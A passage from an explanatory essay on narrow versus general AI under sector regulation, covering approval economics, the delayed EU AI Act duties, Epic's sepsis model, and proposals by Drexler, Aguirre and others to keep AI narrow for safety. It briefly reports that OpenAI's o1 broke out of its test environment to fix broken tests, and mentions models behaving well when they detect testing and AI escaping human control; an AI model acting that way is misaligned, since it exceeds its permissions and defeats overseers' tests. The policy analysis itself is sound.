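| Each added function costs $0.6 million | 21 |
| A separate approval costs only $0.5 million | 41 |
| The maker replaces the shared model twice and retests every function each time | 81 |
| The maker replaces the shared model three times and retests every function each time | Never |

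The last two rows assume that the narrow models stay unchanged. That may be unfair to the broad system, but suppliers often replace general models, and a change to a shared model can affect all of its functions. A regulator's policy on updates could therefore greatly affect the outcome. If the regulator accepted a small sample of retests, the broad system could compete with far fewer functions. General models could also make narrow software cheaper to write, test and document. The cost of separate approvals might then fall to $0.5 million, and a broad system would need 41 functions to compete.

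The calculation leaves out revenue, so it overstates the advantage of the broad system when some of its functions have few buyers. It also omits the risk that a serious fault in the shared model could force the maker to withdraw all 12 functions at once, whereas a fault in one narrow model would usually affect only that product.

A small company that sells a single function could still build it on a foundation model if the model's developer had already paid the shared cost. The number of functions a company sells is therefore a poor guide to how broad its product's underlying model is.

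### Europe's high-risk rules and their delay

The rules a company plans around may change before its product is ready. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but many of its duties start later. The heaviest of these for lenders and insurers apply to "high-risk" systems and cover data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a note by the law firm William Fry, explains that these systems may include ones that assess people's creditworthiness or support risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on the list, and the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu also makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

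The high-risk duties for credit and insurance were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU will apply the requirements to aviation separately, through its aviation regulation.

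The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month. The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the final law uses fixed dates.

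Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic who considers the high-risk duties excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they only give Brussels more time. She is right that the core duties for a credit-scoring system remain much the same. But the delay is 16 months, and a lender could test and adopt a general model before the duties apply. Until then, European privacy law still requires automated decisions to be explained, and developers of general-purpose models still have separate duties under the AI Act, which have applied since August 2025.

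Two details of the high-risk rules favour narrow systems. First, high-risk systems already in use before the new dates generally have to comply only once somebody significantly changes their design. A bank could leave a scorecard unchanged for years, while a supplier might update a general model several times a year, though regulators would have to decide which updates were significant. Second, William Fry reports that under the Commission's guidelines, which were still a draft in May 2026, a system with a broad intended purpose counts as high-risk as a whole if even one of its functions is high-risk. If that interpretation stands, the seller of a general office assistant will have good reason to exclude credit scoring from its stated uses, or to sell a separate product for it.

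The rules for medical devices could change again before they apply. The Commission can limit some of the AI Act's duties where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify how. US bank regulators loosened their rules in April 2026, when they replaced their old guidance on models with SR 26-2. Several of these changes mainly reduce paperwork for narrow models rather than help general ones.

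### A narrow model that was hard to audit

A narrow purpose makes a model easier to audit, but it doesn't ensure that anybody will audit it. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's only task was to score each patient's risk of sepsis. It was a form of logistic regression, so outsiders could in principle have followed its arithmetic, but Epic kept it proprietary.

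Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases although it raised alerts for 18% of patients, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US institute that supported the research. About one alert in eight was correct. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the AUROC as 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Alerts are most useful for patients whom clinicians have missed, but the model caught such patients in only 7% of all sepsis cases.

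Much of the disagreement came from what each side counted as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Another possible cause, which Wong and colleagues mention, is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors usually order those once they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after the doctor has acted can look accurate in a test but be of little help on the ward. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests produced AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

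Epic's second version replaced the logistic regression with boosted trees and let hospitals tune the model on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The less interpretable model was clearly better, though Epic had also corrected some of the old model's faults.

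The new version still has practical weaknesses. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch that share, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

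Regulators have responded inconsistently to sepsis models in general. In September 2022 the FDA published guidance that such tools should be regulated as medical devices, TechTarget reported. The January 2026 version removed most of the wording that automatically classified software for time-critical decisions as a device, according to the National Law Review. It still lists sepsis alerts among device functions, according to the training provider CITI Program. On 30 April 2026 the FDA issued its decision letter for a sepsis tool from another company, Bayesian Health. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) shows that the tool may only supplement a clinician's judgment and has not been validated for some groups, including children and maternity patients.

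From January 2025, a separate rule required federally certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it supplied, including its purpose, training data, validation and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, so the requirement reached far more products than FDA review did. A card could have prompted a hospital to ask in advance how Epic had defined sepsis, though it would not have replaced Michigan's test.

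On 26 October 2026, health officials finalised a rule that removes the requirement, and most of the rule takes effect on 27 December. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and should save about $1.5 billion. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, and large ones can run their own tests, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Michigan could run its own test because the model gave a single score and the hospital's records showed who had developed sepsis. A small hospital may have the same kind of records but nobody to analyse them.

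## Proposals to keep AI narrow for safety

Some people who worry about AI would like much more of it to be narrow. They fear that a highly capable general system acting on its own could escape human control, or give enormous power to whoever runs it. They think people can get most of AI's benefits without building such a system. Nobody designed the existing markets for narrow AI, such as scan software and car insurance pricing, as a defence against these dangers.

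### Three versions of the idea

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that even extremely advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part, rather than a single agent with goals of its own. Developing new services would itself be a service. If a hospital wanted software to detect a rare fracture, one system might propose a design, another would train the detector, and a third would try to make it fail. Others would test it before release, check it in use and supply upgrades based on data from every hospital that had it. Together, such systems could eventually do almost anything, but none would need to rewrite itself or pursue anything beyond its task.

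Drexler wanted to limit what each system does, not what it knows. A translation system can draw on broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. By that standard, Aidoc's scan software is a narrow service even though it runs on a foundation model. He suggested guidelines for developers but no legal limits on training or deployment. He thought safety measures would spread more easily if they didn't slow developers down, and companies were already building AI this way. He also admitted that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

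Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". That judgement seems generous, because developers now sell general agents that do many kinds of work with one underlying model, though those agents do use separate tools.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants governments to limit AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (acting without much supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (matching human experts). A self-driving car is autonomous, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, performs at expert level, but both are narrow. The table gives his proposed rules, with examples. A safety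 case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before deployment | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing | A bot that answers a few set questions |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use | Scan software as accurate as an expert |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits | An expert-level chatbot that can only answer questions |
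| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off switch nobody can remove | An agent that does most office work at expert level |
| 4 | Any, if above a computing cap | Banned | Banned | A model trained with more than 10^27 operations |

The ban in the last row would continue until countries agreed to lift the cap. A second cap would prevent any model from running faster than 10^20 operations per second.

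Aguirre would also make companies strictly liable for systems strong in all three properties, so they would have to pay for harm even if no one proved fault. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing an agency or an accredited auditor that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. He defines a narrow system as one designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. He thinks such a system could still be harmful, and that an expert virology system, for example, should probably face more scrutiny than its tier suggests.

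The computing caps would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If that rate held for the most capable models, after three years a developer could match with 10^27 operations a model that had once needed nearly 16 times as many. To hold capability at the original level, governments would have to cut the cap to about 6 × 10^25 operations. Aguirre acknowledges the problem and expects regulators to lower the cap or eventually replace it with rules based on risk.

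In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman (2025) promises systems that far exceed human experts but tend to be specific to one domain and have real limits on their autonomy. He expects them to be easier to control than an unbounded system. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's program MAI-DxO solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases. He says human doctors reach about 20% at most and order many more expensive tests.

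However, a system that can diagnose any disease is much broader than one that flags brain bleeds. Suleyman calls MAI-DxO an orchestrator, a program that coordinates other models, and those models could be as general as Microsoft liked. He also wants to build an AI companion to help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, which is about as general as a product can be. His proposal therefore restricts autonomy more clearly than generality, and it binds only Microsoft. He concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the plan as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in the race to build general AI. The promise may still be sincere, but Microsoft would have a strong reason to loosen its limits if rivals pulled ahead.

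### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks arrangements like these are unstable. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he discusses AI that only supplies information or predictions and leaves the decisions to people. He argues that users will keep replacing such tools with agents that act on their own.

One reason is speed. If software takes over every step except a person's review, then

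greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the original time that the person takes

If a loan officer's work takes up half the time needed to process a loan, software can at most double the speed, however good it becomes. People who mostly approve a machine's suggestions also lose the skill to correct them. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, human players at first improved on the programs' choices, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

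Branwen's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. It can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough training it should at least match a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that laboratories also build agents because users want them. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, although nobody had asked it to act as an agent in that way.

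The argument about speed is persuasive for trading shares, where milliseconds matter, but much less so for a mortgage application that waits two weeks for documents. It is also an argument for autonomy, which a narrow system can have. The eye test LumineticsCore already works without a doctor, and a scorecard can refuse a loan without a loan officer. A government could relieve much of the pressure by allowing narrow systems to act alone.

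The argument about intelligence is harder to answer, because it implies that general agents will eventually beat narrow tools at the tools' own tasks. Aguirre partly agrees, warning that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Drexler, by contrast, expected competition to give companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Branwen allows that legal regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

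### Slow adoption without a ban

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect adoption in safety-critical work to be slow anyway. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

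In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether they will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on simple regression models with a few hand-picked factors. Random forests were rare, and none used transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting more complex models to safety, because it is hard to test such models for every situation that might arise.

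Loan decisions and insurance prices fit their account well. Radiology fits less well, since the FDA has cleared many opaque networks. The version of Epic's sepsis model that failed was the simpler one, and its more complex replacement did better, so the example is weaker evidence of the danger of complex models than they suggest. Doctors took up chat assistants quickly. Adoption seems slow where the law controls the output and much faster where a professional can open a web page.

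In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their argument that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so policy should intervene at deployment, and the speed of development matters less. This supports rules for particular uses, but not using those rules to slow down AI laboratories.

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics think development matters a great deal. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to overcome the limits the two describe. *Lab vs. Life* examines their claim that each advance must wait for wide deployment of the previous one. It suggests that an AI with superhuman coding ability might have general skills that let it advance elsewhere with little feedback. *AI is not normal technology* accepts several of their points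 about slow adoption, but objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. They are surely right about hospitals, since a model that doubled its ability overnight would still need clearance to be sold for reading scans. The critics are more convincing about AI laboratories, which need no clearance to use their own models and where AI already does a growing share of the research.

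### Who would bear the cost

If general models become better than narrow ones at a regulated task, excluding the general models will hurt people. Suppose, using invented rates, that a narrow detector misses 10% of brain bleeds and a general model misses 6%. For every 10,000 patients with a bleed, requiring the narrow detector would leave another 400 undetected. If anything like MAI-DxO's advantage over doctors held up in clinics, excluding such systems could do a lot of harm.

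Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay cures and acknowledges this as a real drawback. He still thinks waiting is wise, because people can get the benefits later but cannot undo a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument about superintelligence but a poor one for keeping a well-tested general model out of a radiology department, because later benefits would not help a patient whose bleed goes unnoticed this year.

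Excluding language models from lending would probably do little harm for now, since boosted trees have predicted default better than they have in published tests. A rule requiring interpretable models could harm borrowers more. In the comparison by Pratama and Tseng, logistic regression wrongly marked many more good borrowers as likely defaulters than a random forest did. A government that wanted narrow models for safety could still allow random forests, which are also narrow.

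Approval rules can also protect established companies. If approval costs $1 million, a company that expects a million uses has to recover $1 per use, while a newcomer that expects 50,000 has to recover $20. This might put narrow models at a disadvantage, because the developers of general models are among the companies best able to pay. A start-up with one good detector could fail to raise the money, and a hospital would then buy from a large company instead. Regulators could reduce the problem by charging small firms less or by publishing standard test sets that anyone could use.

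Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection to requiring licences to build powerful models. They argue that fewer companies would build them, so more products would rely on the same model and share its weaknesses, just as computers running Windows once shared flaws that let worms spread among them.

### Would rules for hospitals and banks slow the laboratories?

A rule that only approved models may flag scans or refuse loans applies when someone sells or uses a model for that purpose. It doesn't stop a developer from training a larger model. Aguirre makes a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act, which he says could keep superintelligence off the European market without preventing anyone from developing it.

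The rule would not reduce use inside the laboratories either. A developer could keep its best model away from every hospital and bank and still use thousands of copies for its own research, which is the most dangerous use if the AI Futures Project is right. Aguirre's cap on running speed would cover this use, because the cap applies to all models, including those never released to customers.

That leaves money. A rule might slow development by cutting the revenue that pays for it:

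revenue lost = share from the regulated industries × share of that for regulated decisions × share the developer can't replace

Suppose these industries supply 20% of a developer's revenue, a quarter of that pays for the regulated decisions themselves, and the developer recovers half of the lost sales by supplying models for use inside narrow products. It then loses 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of its revenue. The share that pays for regulated decisions is probably low in practice, since general models mostly do the work around those decisions. For example, a rule about cleared devices would not affect OpenEvidence's business with doctors.

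A growing company would soon make that up. The table uses invented figures to show how long it would take to reach the revenue it would otherwise have started with.

| Revenue lost | Delay if revenue doubles every year | Delay if revenue grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13 days | 35 days |
| 5% | 27 days | 71 days |
| 20% | 4 months | 10 months |

To reach the last row, governments would have to keep general models out of these industries entirely, even for summarising letters. Even then, the developer could move its sales staff to industries with no such rule.

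The calculation leaves out investors, who fund a lot of development in the hope of much larger markets later. Aguirre describes the potential market as a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output. A permanent bar on general models in medicine and finance would shrink that market, and investors might react before any revenue disappeared. But they might also decide that AI for writing software was a better investment, which would direct more money towards the skill most useful for building the next model.

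A rule that keeps general models out of an industry could also deprive their developers of experience. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have to learn from real use in each industry, because much of what organisations know is unwritten. If so, excluding general models from hospitals would slow their progress in medicine. It would slow their progress much less in programming or AI research, where laboratories can get that experience in-house.

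Such rules would also do little about deliberate misuse. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. A criminal can seek a model's help with a cyberattack whether or not it is approved for use in mortgage lending.

Sector rules therefore look very weak as a way to slow the most capable general models. To do much more, they would have to cover how laboratories train the models or use them internally.

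### What narrow markets could protect

Sector rules are easier to justify if the aim is to protect the sector. A triage program that can only flag scans will not send a patient the wrong prescription, and its maker can measure how often the flags are wrong. If the program starts to fail, the hospital can switch it off without losing its billing and appointment systems.

Separate narrow systems could also keep a sector running when a general model fails. Suppose one general model handles 80% of a country's loan applications and its developer has to withdraw it after an attack. Lenders with a separate credit scorecard could continue processing applications the same day, unless that system also calls the general model. A regulator would therefore have to check supposedly separate systems for this dependency to know how much protection the country had.

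People can lose skills by relying on narrow tools as well as general ones. Branwen gives the example of drivers who follow satellite navigation, and the Polish study of colonoscopies suggests that doctors may have the same problem. Practice preserves skill, so a radiology department that reads 20,000 scans a year could have its doctors read 1,000 of them without AI. If the software normally saves two minutes a scan, this would add about 33 hours of work a year. The software could check those scans afterwards, so that patients would lose little and the doctors would learn what they had missed.

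Regulated markets also train people to test AI. Aguirre wants developers of powerful systems to support their safety cases with numbers, such as the probability of a particular failure, and with reasons to believe them. Aircraft certifiers, bank validators and device reviewers already ask for roughly this kind of evidence. Their experience would help in deciding such things as who should run a test and what counts as a significant change. It would help less when a general model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, which hardly ever happens with a program that scores loans. A regulator that had seen only narrow models might also be badly prepared for a general one, so it would be sensible to allow a few general models into supervised trials.

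### Four instruments compared

Governments could encourage narrow models in several ways, and each would give companies a different way round it.

| Instrument | What it would change | What it would leave alone | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by function | Which products companies may sell for a named decision | Training, laboratory use and undeclared uses | Sell a general product without naming the decision |
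| Strict liability with a safe harbour for narrow systems | The expected cost of building and selling general agents | Harms that nobody can trace, or that exceed the company's assets | Call an agent passive, or sell it through a company with few assets |
| Public purchasing | What public hospitals and agencies buy | Private buyers | Use a general assistant bought for office work |
| Mandatory fallback | Whether services can continue without their main model | Which model decides on a normal day | Write a plan and never try it, or use a backup with the same model inside |

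Approval by function is the most familiar proposal, and it lets a regulator treat tasks within the same field differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think it may be a mistake to label whole fields such as insurance high-risk, because the tasks within a field range from making decisions about a person to reading text off a form. But approval by function depends on the regulator knowing what people use the product for. If an employee can paste a loan application into a general chatbot and copy out the answer, the lender has an unapproved credit model, even if nobody meant to create one. A regulator could respond by inspecting how lenders reach decisions as well as the products that software companies sell.

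Strict liability can make a narrow product more profitable than a general agent by making the company pay for all the harm its product causes, even when victims can't prove fault. Suppose a general agent would earn a company $50 million a year and cause $40 million of harm, while a narrow product would earn $30 million and cause $8 million. If victims can prove fault for only a quarter of the harm, the company keeps $40 million from the agent and $28 million from the narrow product, so it sells the agent. Under strict liability, it would keep only $10 million from the agent and $22 million from the narrow product.

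Liability becomes a weaker incentive once the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $100 billion, for example, has a financial reason to worry about only a tenth of a $1 trillion disaster. Aguirre would also make executives personally liable in the worst cases, but he agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks. He sees it as a measure governments can adopt quickly while they write regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the cause of a harm can be hard to establish and that fear of lawsuits can deter useful work.

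The wording of the safe harbours would also matter. Aguirre's scheme offers one to passive systems as well as narrow ones, so a general chatbot that only gave advice might keep ordinary liability, which would give a hospital no new reason to prefer a narrow tool. But he would count a system as passive only if modest modifications could not turn it into an agent. Most leading general models would probably fail that test, although companies would dispute what counts as a modest modification.

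Governments can favour narrow AI through public purchasing without banning general models. A health ministry could decide that its hospitals will buy only auditable, single-purpose software for certain decisions, which would give makers of such software a dependable market. Aguirre goes further and wants the US government to fund controllable, trustworthy AI on the scale of the Apollo programme. Narayanan and Kapoor see risks in governments adopting AI too fast or too slowly. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, but a government that avoids AI may find private companies doing its basic work with less accountability. A purchasing rule also needs to cover how staff use software they already have, since many offices will have bought a general assistant for writing emails.

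A mandatory fallback would be the least burdensome proposal. A hospital or bank could use whichever approved model worked best, provided it could show that it could manage without it for, say, a week. Patients and borrowers would lose little accuracy, and the preparation would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly. The proposal resembles the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to restrictions on releasing models, which they think would delay the spread of similar abilities by a few months at most. They are especially suspicious of measures that act on harms nobody has yet seen, burden people who didn't cause them and bypass normal lawmaking. Aguirre's suggested first step, in which the US executive branch tells companies to halt the largest training runs on national security grounds, comes close to meeting all three conditions, whereas an ordinary regulator could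 introduce a fallback rule.

Without a test, nobody knows whether a fallback works until they need it. A regulator could test one by having a bank switch off its main model on a day the bank did not choose, then counting the late applications and wrong decisions. If the backup also stopped, the test could reveal that the two systems shared a supplier.
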